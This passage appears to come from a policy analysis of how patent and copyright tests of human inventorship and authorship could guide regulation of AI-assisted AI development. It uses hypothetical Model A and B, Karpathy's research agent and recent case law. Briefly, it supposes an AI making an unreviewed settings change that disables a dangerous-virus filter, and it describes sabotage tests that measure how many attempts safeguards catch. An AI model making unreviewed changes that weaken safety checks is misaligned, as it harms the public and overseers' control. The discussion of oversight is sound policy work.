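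The USPTO has not explained whether someone can conceive an invention by reading an AI system's output. Suppose an engineer learns every feature of a new training method by reading Model A's description of it. If a colleague had written the description, the engineer would have learned of someone else's invention and would not be an inventor. But if Model A is only an instrument, reading its output might be more like reading a measurement. The guidance cites old rulings that inventors may use other people's ideas and learn from books or conversation. Those rulings concern inventors who still formed the final idea themselves, so they do not settle whether someone can be an inventor when an AI system supplies the complete idea.

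### An invention that Model A largely produced

Suppose one engineer works with Model A on the change that cut training compute by 15%, and the company claims the change in a patent. The two versions would likely lead to the following results.

| What the engineer does | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a saving, measures it and adopts Model A's change as it stands | Not an inventor, so the company must drop or amend the claim | Probably not an inventor, unless reading the output counts as conception |
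| Finds that the change fails on larger models and redesigns it | Probably an inventor | Probably an inventor, if the engineer settled on the complete new version |
| Builds a special search system and scoring rule for this problem, which then finds the change | Possibly an inventor, through building the system | Uncertain, because the engineer may learn the change only from the output |
| Describes the change in full and has Model A write the code | Inventor | Inventor |

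The two versions differ most clearly over the special search system, but also in how likely anyone is to notice a problem with the named inventor. If the engineer adopted Model A's change unaltered but signed the application as the inventor, an examiner in 2024 had instructions to consider whether that was correct, while an examiner today would probably accept it.

The 2025 approach is harder to follow when there is a second engineer. The Pannu factors would then apply, and each engineer would need to make only a significant contribution. The USPTO does not explain whether the two engineers must together have conceived the whole invention, or whether Model A could supply the rest. If Model A could, two engineers would qualify more easily than one, even if together they had done no more than the one had alone. The more sensible reading is that the people must always conceive the whole invention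 between them, but a team that used Model A heavily would find that rule hard to meet.

### For and against the newer approach

A good legal argument supports the 2025 approach. Courts developed the Pannu factors to decide between people who each claimed a share of an invention. The factors don't fit a dispute in which one side is software, which can't claim a share. In 2024 the USPTO wrote that "it follows" that a single person using AI must satisfy them too, but this was a new use of the test. The conception requirement already excludes people who supply only a goal, so the USPTO didn't need another test to exclude them.

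The newer approach is also easier to administer. Examiners see the application but not the work behind it, so they can rarely tell whether part of a claim came from a person or a model. As AI becomes part of ordinary research, a separate inquiry for AI-assisted inventions would eventually cover nearly every application. The older approach also risked penalizing honest applicants, since those who described their use of AI in detail gave examiners stronger grounds to reject their claims.

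The main objection is that AI is no longer comparable to laboratory equipment. Goldstein and Holman, two lawyers, argue in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026) that AI systems already invent or co-invent molecules, and they call the USPTO's treatment of AI a legal fiction. They want the law to let an invention's owner apply for a patent without naming an inventor, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate a person's role. Such an application would also give regulators useful evidence, because the company would be volunteering that the idea came from a machine.

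The 2024 guidance contains a reply to this proposal. The USPTO argued that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity, and that monopolies on inventions made without it could block later human work. IPKat doubted that the problem would arise often. It expected any valuable AI-assisted invention to involve a significant human contribution. It also thought that once purely AI-derived inventions became normal in a field, they would probably not be valuable enough to justify patents. The first prediction, made in July 2024, looks less secure now that a company can adopt a valuable training change without knowing why it works.

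A further weakness of the newer approach is that courts do not have to follow it. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported in November on an alert from the American law firm Nixon Peabody, which expects defendants in patent lawsuits to argue that an invention had no human inventor. Judges had not yet ruled on the USPTO's view of AI as a tool, and no court appears to have cancelled a patent because an AI system did the inventing. The firm also warns, based on *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that people did invent.

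Nixon Peabody therefore advises companies to make sure every claim has a human inventor and to keep the prompts that prove it. A request to find genes that meet stated criteria in data from particular cancer patients would be good evidence that the AI system was carrying out a person's idea. A request to find every possible treatment in all available cancer data would not be, unless people then creatively selected or tested the results. If no human inventor is clear, the firm suggests considering trade secrecy instead. If AI companies kept their training methods secret, courts would have few chances to settle the question, and regulators would lose the public description that a patent provides.

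### Measuring what is left for people

Most of these decisions determine only who can be named as an inventor on a patent application. Thaler's assertion that DABUS did all the work did not affect the American result, and the result would have been the same if DABUS had done only half. The 2024 guidance came closest to measuring contribution, because it required examiners to compare each patent claim with what a person had added.

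Even so, it measured only the human contribution. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that the key question was whether the named person had contributed enough, not whether the AI system's contribution would have made a human an inventor. Marisa and Raghu, for example, both contributed enough to be inventors, even though their AI system generated the entire structure of the molecule. A regulator that treated a valid human inventor as proof of modest AI involvement would classify their project as human work.

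A regulator could still apply the claim-by-claim method to AI development. A single verdict on Model B would hide the differences between Model A's contributions, as a single verdict on a patent would for its claims. For each major part of the training process, the company could describe what people had decided before they saw Model A's output and what they changed afterwards. For the training code, it would report that people wrote detailed specifications in advance. For the compute-saving change, it could report only that people asked for a saving, measured the result and approved it.

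## How does copyright law decide whether a human is the author?

American copyright law requires human authorship, meaning that a person must determine a work's expressive content, such as the words of a story or the composition of a picture. Courts and the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, have applied this requirement to pictures that people made with AI. Many of their decisions depend on how much control the person had over the AI system's output.

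### Thaler's picture

Stephen Thaler, who tried to patent the inventions of DABUS, also brought the main American copyright case. In 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine. His application named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

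The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. The Act treats machines as tools that people own and repair. The judges did not make any of these features a condition of authorship. A childless person can be an author, and married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even if they had no right to own property. But the judges concluded that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

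The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office adopted its human authorship rule in 1973, and a commission that Congress created the next year compared computers to cameras and typewriters. Its 1978 report called a computer an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct. That description fits a word processor better than it fits Model A, which found a way to save compute that its users cannot explain. But the judges were interpreting a statute from 1976, and they left updating the law to Congress.

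Thaler also claimed the picture as the Creativity Machine's employer, since a company can count as the author of its employees' work. The judges replied that this rule applies only to works created by a human. Finally, he argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The judges would not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office, so they did not decide how much a person must contribute when an AI system helps. A commentator on the Wolters Kluwer copyright blog expects the ruling to have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who used the AI system as the author.

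Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, asked the Supreme Court in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether copyright can cover AI output without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. The court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). It can still consider human authorship in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out.

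### Why prompts usually give too little control

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of how much a person must do to count as the author. It concludes that writing prompts for the AI systems then generally available does not by itself make someone the author of the output.

The Office's reasoning starts with older cases. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait, even though a camera had recorded it, because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the scene. In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Court held that a work needs only a little creativity to qualify for copyright, but that effort cannot replace creativity.

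In cases about commissioned work, authorship depends on how many expressive choices the instructions leave to the person carrying them out. A charity that commissioned a sculpture gave the artist detailed suggestions, but these did not make it an author. In another case, a man who directed a printer in specific detail to rescale and reletter a set of maps was the author, because the printer had only to transcribe what the man had already worked out.

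To show how much a prompt can leave open, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, focus and highly detailed wood. The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt left open, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

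Several commenters on the Office's inquiry argued that revising a prompt many times gives the user enough control to be the author. One compared it to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Office replied that entering a new prompt is only like rolling the dice again, and that accepting a result is not the same as creating it. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. That person had the idea and chose the picture but did not paint it.

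The comparison with chance is less convincing. Jackson Pollock is considered the author of his paintings even though he could not predict where every drop of paint would land. The Office accepts this and distinguishes control from predictability. Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement, and applied the paint with his own movements. But if predictability is not the test, getting two different cats from one prompt is weak evidence that the user lacked control. Some image generators let users fix a starting number, called a seed, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. This makes the result repeatable but gives the user no more control over the cat's breed or pose. The choices that the prompt left open are better evidence that the user lacked control.

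Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a prompt can be detailed enough to make its writer the author. The Office did not rule this out for future systems. It also noted that many systems now rewrite prompts before using them, which could reduce the user's control.

### Selecting, arranging and editing

A person can still hold copyright in part of a work that contains AI output. Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and arranged its pages, but the pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. In February 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office limited the registration to the text and to the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. Copyright did not cover the individual pictures, so anyone could reuse one of them but not the whole comic.

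Another work by Kashtanova, *Rose Enigma*, began as a drawing of a masked face with roses growing from it. An AI system turned the drawing into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the leaves, but not the lighting or the three-dimensional lips and nose.

The Office went further with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made by Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke. He generated a picture, then marked a small area and had the system fill it with something new, repeating this about 35 times. The Office refused his application at first, but in January 2025 it registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. An AI system generated every visible piece of the image, but Keirsey decided which pieces to keep and where to put them.

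The Office does not treat selecting a single output, even from hundreds, as a creative act, and it generally does not register a combination of only two or three elements. Unlike someone who picks a favourite, Keirsey made choices that shaped the composition of the final image. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't set a clear threshold. The Office has not explained whether ten edits would be enough if 35 are.

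### The Allen case

Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office may test its view of prompts. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the law firm Romano Law, he says he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, generating hundreds of variations, choosing among them and editing the results. In August 2025, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page, he compared his use of AI to using a camera.

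In January 2026 the Office asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. It argued that Allen could have claimed whatever parts he had made himself, but not essentially random outputs from repeated prompting, according to *Copyright Office Defendants Say AI-Prompted Art Not Subject To Protections* (Mealey's, 2026). The case was still pending in late May, according to *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

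A second lawsuit may be harder for the Office to win. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, and Sahni's side sued in California on 8 May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Like Kashtanova, Sahni gave the AI system his own work. The Office distinguishes the two cases by saying that Kashtanova's drawing remained clearly visible in the finished picture but Sahni's photograph did not. A judge can compare the photograph with the result, which is easier than assessing 100 hours of prompting.

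### Chinese and British rules

Chinese courts have given more weight to prompts, though not consistently. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who made an image with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, was its author. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court found that those choices reflected his own intellectual achievement. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang ruled against a designer who had used Midjourney to create pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. Her prompts were simple, and she could neither reproduce the pictures nor supply records of how she had made them. Both courts looked for a person's creative choices, so the different outcomes may partly reflect the evidence. But the U.S. Copyright Office would probably reject the kind of prompting and adjustment that the Beijing court accepted.

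British law can protect a work that has no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who makes the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work. Protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made. The government began consulting on the rule again in December 2024, and Parliament does not appear to have repealed it.

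It is unclear who would be the author under the rule when a company uses an AI model that someone else built. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), the High Court held that the designer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the necessary arrangements for the images on screen, even though the images depended on the player's actions. If one company supplied Model A and another used it to write training code, each could claim to have made the arrangements. The supplier resembles the game's designer, but the user of a general-purpose model decides much more than a player does.

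### Joint authors and control

When several people contribute to one work, American courts often look for the person in charge. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), Jefri Aalmuhammed, an expert on Islam, asked the court to recognise him as a joint author of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. He had suggested script changes, helped direct actors, created at least two scenes, translated Arabic dialogue and edited parts of the film.

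The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that Aalmuhammed's help was substantial but held that he was not an author of the film. It considered whether he had controlled the work, whether he and the film-makers had shown that they intended to be joint authors, and whether the film's appeal depended on both contributions in a way nobody could separate. The court said control would often matter most, and Aalmuhammed lacked it because Lee and the studio could accept or reject anything he proposed. The judges worried that writers would stop asking for advice if every valuable helper could claim a share of the work.

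English courts are more willing to recognize joint authorship. Nicholas Martin wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, a film about an amateur soprano. Julia Kogan, an opera singer and his former partner, said she had helped develop the story, characters and musical material. The first trial judge held that Martin was the sole author. In *Kogan v. Martin* (2019), the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the judge had taken too narrow a view of what an author does. A joint author need not have written the words, and there can be joint authorship even when one person has the right to make the final decision. In 2021 a second judge found that Kogan was a joint author and set her share at 20%.

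The judge set Kogan's share by weighing the quality and quantity of what each person had contributed to one screenplay, not by counting lines. Another judge could reasonably have chosen 15% or 25%. That uncertainty is tolerable when two people are dividing income, since a small error costs each of them a little money. A percentage is attractive to a regulator because it could be compared with a threshold, but the same uncertainty would matter far more if a ban began at 20%.

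### Model A's training code

Copyright protects computer programs as written works, so the same tests apply to the 80% of Model B's training code that Model A writes. Writing the specifications doesn't necessarily make the engineers authors. In a 1989 case about payroll software, an American court held that a customer who explained what a program should do was not its author. Even when the engineers specify a precise rule for removing near-duplicate documents, the programmer still chooses the structure, names and order of steps. If Model A makes those choices, much of the resulting code probably has no author and no copyright.

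Patent law would probably reach the opposite result, because a detailed specification can make the engineer the sole inventor. A person could therefore own the invention in a file even though nobody owns the file's wording.

The company would still own some of the code's expression. An engineer who writes a working program and asks Model A to translate it into a faster programming language keeps the copyright in whatever parts of the original remain recognisable, as Kashtanova did with the drawing. Engineers can also get protection by substantially rewriting Model A's code or by creatively arranging many AI-written pieces into a larger program. Carefully reviewing and approving every line would not be enough.

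American law rarely forces a company to separate the human-written parts of a work from the AI-generated parts. Copyright arises without registration, and a company normally needs to register only if it wants to sue. The application must then disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what people contributed. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, and used copyright notices to have copies removed from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude had written much of the code, so it was unclear how much of it was protected by copyright. No court appears to have decided the question.

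### Model B's weights

Model B's weights are harder to fit into copyright law, because nobody writes them. No engineer decides that a particular weight should be 0.0173.

The best argument for human authorship is that the engineers are like a nature photographer who sets up a camera for an animal to trigger. The photographer can own the copyright in the picture without controlling when the animal appears. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office, that copyright rests mainly on the angle, location, speed and exposure the photographer chose. The effects of those choices are visible in the picture. The engineers' choices of data and network design affect Model B's abilities, but it is hard to identify any of their own expression in its weights. Copyright does not cover their training method either.

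The company might instead rely on its choice of training examples. A creatively selected collection can have its own copyright, even if other people wrote everything in it. But it is unclear whether someone who copies the weights also copies that selection. Courts have disagreed about whether training material remains in a model. In November 2025 the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. Even if the Munich court is right, the lyrics belong to the songwriters, so their presence in the weights does not make the AI company the author of the weights.

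British law might reach a different answer by treating the weights as a computer-generated work. The author would then probably be the company that arranged the training. The company would still have to show that the weights were original, which British courts now usually take to mean that they are the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that standard.

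The larger difficulty for a regulator is that the weights would probably fail the American test even if no other AI system had helped build Model B. Even if people wrote all the training code and examples by hand, the training program would still set the weights. A rule based on human authorship of the weights would therefore give the same result for nearly every model.

### What carries over to regulation

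The Copyright Office's practice of assessing a single work part by part is the most useful one for a regulator. The registration of *Zarya of the Dawn* covers the comic's text and arrangement but not its pictures, rather than labeling the whole comic human or AI-generated. A report on Model B could also treat each part separately, and its entries, unlike patent claims, would not depend on a lawyer's wording.

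The division works less well once training has mixed the parts together. Nobody can pick out the weights that came from Model A's 30% of the post-training examples the way a reader can pick out a picture in a comic. The report would therefore have to describe what went into Model B.

Control is also a useful measure, but copyright law uses the word in two ways. In *Aalmuhammed*, Lee had control because he could reject any suggestion. By that standard, the company's staff controlled everything Model A did, including the compute-saving change they could not explain. The U.S. Copyright Office requires more, because a user who can reject every picture still does not control what the next one contains. By the Office's standard, the staff controlled the code they specified closely but not the compute-saving change. A regulator that wants to know whether people direct AI development or only approve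 it should use the Office's standard.

Copyright protection is a poor guide to risk. An engineer could rename every variable in a model's training program, rewrite the comments and reorganise the files. Those edits might earn some copyright protection, yet the program would train exactly the same model. Changing a single number that controls how fast the model learns is too small an edit to count as authorship, but it could ruin the training run or greatly improve it.

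Copyright is less useful as a test for a regulator because courts remove functional material before they compare two programs. Under a test that an American appeals court adopted in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a judge sets aside ideas, standard elements and anything needed for efficiency. That often includes the details that make training faster or cheaper, so the block-size rule that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini could fall largely outside copyright, no matter who wrote it.

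A copyright test can also miss an AI system's contribution entirely. The Office considers a work fully human if its author used AI to brainstorm but did not include the AI system's output. Suppose Model A explains a new training method to an engineer, who then uses it to train Model B with code she writes herself. She is the sole author of the code, even though the method that makes Model B more capable came from Model A.

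## Where do these tests fail when applied to AI development?

Legislators and judges developed the tests of inventorship and authorship to decide who should receive a patent or a copyright. A regulator who used them to judge AI development would run into several problems. Better drafting could fix the requirement of a human mind, the lack of a patent claim to judge, and the unclear status of earlier models in a chain. The other problems arise because the tests are meant to reward people for new work. As a result, the tests discount routine work, companies have a reason to exaggerate what people did, inventiveness matters more than danger, and courts can decide late without much harm.

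### The mind requirement

Conception, by definition, takes place in the mind of an inventor. If a law required companies to report every advance that an AI system "conceived", a company could answer that Model A has no mind and so has conceived nothing. It could say this without disputing any facts about what Model A did. The USPTO's 2025 guidance, which treats AI systems as tools, would support this answer.

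Goldstein and Holman argue that the guidance merges the question of who conceived an invention with the question of whom the law allows an applicant to name as its inventor. They separate the two with examples from drug research. In one, published in 2025, researchers had identified the signalling protein TNF as a promising target in a rare form of Castleman's disease, a disorder of the lymph nodes. An AI system separately estimated how likely each approved drug was to treat each disease and ranked adalimumab first for this one. A patient who had not responded to other treatments then went into long-term remission on adalimumab. Goldstein and Holman ask whether a human colleague who had picked out the drug would be a joint inventor. To answer, a court would compare the choice of drug with what the researchers already knew, and would not need to decide whether the AI system has a mind.

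A regulator could write the same comparison into a rule, so that Model A's contribution counts whenever it would have counted coming from a member of staff. The USPTO guidance bases the analysis of conception on whether the inventor can describe the invention "with particularity", which is a practical substitute for examining the inventor's thoughts. Model A's output can contain such a description, so a regulator could look for the first complete description of a change, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

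A judge might reject the company's argument even without this wording, since courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that gives it no effect. But the company could delay its reports until a court ruled, and one sentence in the statute would prevent that.

### What exactly would a regulator judge?

A patent claim lists the features that someone must have conceived, but AI development has no equivalent. A regulator could assess an AI system's contribution to a code change, a training method, a training run or a whole model, and might reach a different answer for each.

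An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, shows how much the choice matters. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an AI coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. He had written the agent's instructions, including what it must not change and when it should stop.

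| Unit | Who did what |
|---|---|
| One experiment | The agent chose a change, ran the test and used the result |
| The 20 changes together | The agent found them, using the goal and limits Karpathy had set |
| The method of searching | Karpathy designed it |
| The trained model | Karpathy supplied a 630-line program, and the agent altered parts of it |

If companies could choose the unit, they would choose one that kept them under the threshold. If the threshold applied to each change, a company could split a large improvement into small ones. If it applied to the whole model, the company could make the AI system's share look smaller by comparing its work with everything people had done since the project began. Patent lawyers have similar freedom when they draft claims, but once the patent office grants the patent, both sides in a dispute have to argue about the same words.

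The best reply is that officials can assess contributions without claims, as the Copyright Office did when it examined *Zarya of the Dawn* part by part. A regulator could also specify the units itself, such as every adopted change to the training process and every full training run, but it would have to update the list as methods changed. The monitoring bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has only one unit, the frontier system, so a single estimate for Model B could combine restarting failed jobs with discovering a better training method.

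### Four hundred small improvements

Karpathy's 20 changes contributed about half a percent each on average. Under the *HIP* judgment on bacon cooking, a court compares a contribution with the whole invention. Any one of these changes might look insignificant compared with a complete training process.

Suppose Model A makes 400 changes to a company's training process over a year, and each raises efficiency by 0.2%. Each gain applies to a process that the earlier changes have already improved, so the gains multiply:

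1.002⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.2

The company can now do with its compute what would have taken 2.2 times as much compute a year earlier. Efficiency doubles at about the 347th change, although that change is no more impressive than the first. A regulator who judged each of the 400 changes separately would dismiss them all.

The calculation assumes that the gains don't overlap, but they often do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several well-known improvements to language models, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the improved model would need 21.7 times less compute than an older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, about a third of the expected gain was missing. If the 400 changes lost the same share, they would multiply efficiency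 by about 1.7 instead of 2.2, which is still a large effect from changes that each look trivial. A company can avoid most of this error by measuring each change on top of the ones it has already adopted.

The same research gives a stronger reason to ignore small contributions. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at the amounts of compute common in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two innovations: the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A test that looked only for large ideas would therefore have caught most of the progress in the study.

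However, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, and the researchers extrapolated to larger ones. The figures also describe a period when people found most small improvements by hand, and an AI agent makes them much easier to find. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, left Karpathy's system running overnight on a company model and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Small changes could account for more of the progress in future, so a rule that ignores them would be risky.

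A regulator could solve part of the problem by applying its threshold to the combined effect of all the changes an AI system made. But this would still leave out the code that Model A writes to people's specifications, even if that code lets the company test ten times as many ideas. Patent law deliberately excludes such work. A regulator could reasonably count it, but would then be measuring how much AI had sped up the company rather than testing for inventorship.

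### When Model B helps to build Model C

Patent law also limits how far back credit can go. Goldstein and Holman discuss *Vanderbilt v. ICOS*, a 2010 dispute over tadalafil, the drug sold as Cialis. Scientists at Vanderbilt University had researched the same class of compounds, and the university argued that they were joint inventors of the drug. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the evidence did not show that the drug's inventors had relied on the Vanderbilt work when they conceived the compound. In *Dana-Farber*, by contrast, the earlier findings about PD-L1 counted because they came from a collaboration and led directly to the treatment.

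Suppose Model A devises a training method that makes Model B much better at research, and Model B then devises a different method for training Model C. Patent law would give Model A no share in the second method, even if Model B could not have found it without Model A's help. This is sensible for people, because a teacher should not own part of everything a student later invents. But a regulator may care most about Model A's indirect contribution, because recursive self-improvement depends on such contributions.

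A threshold that applies to one generation at a time can miss the combined effect of several. If each new model makes the company 1.3 times as fast at AI development as its predecessor did, no single generation reaches a threshold of 1.5, but after three the company works about 2.2 times as fast. Counting AI contributions to every ancestor would instead cover nearly every new model, because nearly all of them now descend from one that AI helped to build.

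The House bill does not specify whether Model A, which the company used only on Model B, also counts as contributing to Model C. This may not matter if the company reports each step, since officials could then combine the reports on Models B and C to see the whole chain.

That solution works only if every model in the chain has a report. The bill ties disclosure to a test before release, so if the company keeps Model B for its own researchers, there may be no test and no report. Model B could also come from a supplier that has told the company nothing about how it built the model. Better drafting could close both gaps by covering internal models and requiring suppliers to pass on basic information about how they built theirs.

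### Telling different agencies different things

In most inventorship disputes, each side has something to gain. Young Jae Choi could earn money by proving he had helped design the trocar, and Barr wanted to sell AZT. An AI system does not claim a share of a patent. If a company overstates what its engineers did, the first party with a reason to object may be a competitor it sues for infringement years later.

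Crouch (2025), in *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, argues that the current guidance makes this worse, because anyone close to an invention can sign the oath and someone will always be willing to do so. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expects applicants to lie about who made AI-generated inventions and the patent office to let them, according to PC Mag's *US Patent Office* (2025). Goldstein and Holman considered a law that would bar courts from cancelling a patent on the ground that an AI system had conceived the invention. They rejected it partly because it might tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their role.

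Patent incentives also affect the evidence that a regulator would later see. Goldstein and Holman's law firm, Sterne Kessler, suggests that companies ask their scientists questions while the work is under way, such as which experiments they plan next and what they expect to learn. The answers are meant to show that a scientist is directing the process and not just watching an AI system produce a result. This is ordinary legal advice and the answers may be true, but a company that follows it will collect much better evidence of what its people did than of what Model A did.

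A rule that restricted AI-led development would give the company the same reason to emphasise its employees' role to a regulator. Latta's proposed antitrust defence would have given it a reason to emphasise the AI's role instead. After an accident, a company might also prefer to say that Model A, not an employee, chose a harmful change. The same company could therefore tell the patent office that an engineer conceived the compute-saving change and tell a regulator that Model A did.

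American patent law already has a remedy for some contradictions of this kind. In *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue* (2022), the USPTO told applicants to make sure their statements to it about an invention matched their statements to other government agencies. It also warned companies not to keep important information from the patent office by isolating their patent lawyers from the lawyers seeking approval for a drug.

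The notice cites *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc.* (2021), a case about an adrenaline injection. Belcher had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that an acidity range of pH 2.8 to 3.3 was the "old" one, and it went back to that range at least partly to get the drug approved sooner. Its patent application then presented the same range as a "critical" discovery. Belcher's chief science officer had worked on both the FDA and patent applications and knew of existing products within the range, but he did not tell the patent office about them. The Federal Circuit agreed that he had meant to deceive the office and that Belcher could not enforce the patent.

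This serious penalty would give AI companies a reason to be careful. Chun (2022), writing for a health law centre at Harvard, thought the USPTO's aims were noble but its notice would be disruptive in practice. A further difficulty for AI development is that the company's two statements about the compute-saving change might not contradict each other, since the USPTO has not ruled out that an engineer can conceive an invention by reading an AI system's output. And if a restriction gave the company the same reason to exaggerate the human role in both statements, they could be consistent and still wrong.

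A regulator could ask for facts instead of legal conclusions. It is harder for a company to give two different answers to "Who wrote the first complete description of this change?" than to "Who conceived it?" The regulator could also share the answers with the patent office. But as long as a patent depends on human conception, companies will have a reason to say that a person conceived the invention.

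### Inventive changes and dangerous changes

Suppose Model A changes one line while tidying up some settings overnight, and the training program then skips the filter that removes instructions for making dangerous viruses. Nobody reads the change before training resumes. In the same week, Model A invents a new formula for adjusting the weights, and a team tests it for two months before using it on Model B. A regulator should worry more about the settings change, even though any programmer could have made it and the formula might deserve a patent.

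One metric that Chan and colleagues propose is a record of what Model A may do without approval, which would alert a regulator to the risk of such a change. For another, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's working environment, then count how many attempts its safeguards catch. If the safeguards caught only half, the regulator would have good reason to worry about any unread change, however simple.

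Inventiveness is relevant to risk. Chan and colleagues note that automated research could produce results that people find hard to understand, perhaps because they use new mathematics. A new method is harder to check than a familiar one, and it may improve a model's capabilities more. For example, staff could not explain the change that cut Model B's training compute by 15%. A test of inventiveness would therefore identify some of the changes that need the most attention.

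It would also flag new methods that staff had checked thoroughly and miss routine changes that nobody had checked. Routine changes are especially likely to escape review because there are so many. One person would need ten working weeks to read the 400 small improvements at one hour each.

Rewording the test of inventiveness would not fix this. Patents are meant to encourage new ideas, whether or not anyone has checked them for safety. A regulator would need a separate test of how much damage a change could do and how well people had reviewed it.

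### Deciding in advance

Patent disputes are slow. Belcher applied for its patent in August 2014, sued Hospira in 2017 and went to trial in 2019. The appeal court ruled in September 2021, seven years after the application. AI companies release new models every few months, so if a ruling on Model B's development took as long, hardly anyone would still be using the model by then.

The delay is tolerable in patent law because most mistakes about inventors are easy to correct, usually by having a court or the patent office add the missing name. Goldstein and Holman describe a rare exception, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), in which the patent was invalid because nobody could find the missing inventor. Even then, the owner lost only a patent. If a dangerous model escapes human control, or if thousands of people have downloaded its weights, a later ruling cannot undo that.

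Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have often regulated new technologies only after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They argue that acting after a disaster may be too late with AI systems more intelligent than people, and that companies should need approval in advance, as they do for aircraft and new drugs. They also warn that the procedures American agencies must follow may be too slow for AI.

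Patent examiners make decisions about inventors before any dispute begins, so early decisions are possible. A regulator could copy them by deciding provisionally and correcting its mistakes later. But examiners presume that the applicant has named the right inventors, which is the fact a regulator would have to check.

The main obstacle is that much of the evidence does not exist yet, and a faster procedure would not change that. Before Model A starts searching for a way to save compute, nobody knows whether it will find one, how large the saving will be, or how much of the idea will come from people. In the CRISPR dispute, judges relied on months of later experiments to decide whether an idea had been complete. A regulator who must decide beforehand can judge only the company's plan, including what Model A may change without approval and who will review the results.

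The House bill would not provide even that. The developer would have to disclose its use of AI before release, but after most of the development, including Model A's contribution, was finished.

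## What records could prove who did the work?

American courts do not accept an inventor's word alone as proof of an invention. In *Weaver v. Houchin* (2012), Weaver relied on oral testimony to establish co-inventorship. The Federal Circuit held that the testimony failed as a matter of law without corroboration, meaning evidence beyond the testimony. The court noted that the rule is ultimately meant to prevent fraud. AI companies will often have a reason to exaggerate what their engineers did, so a regulator would need a similar rule and records that could satisfy it.

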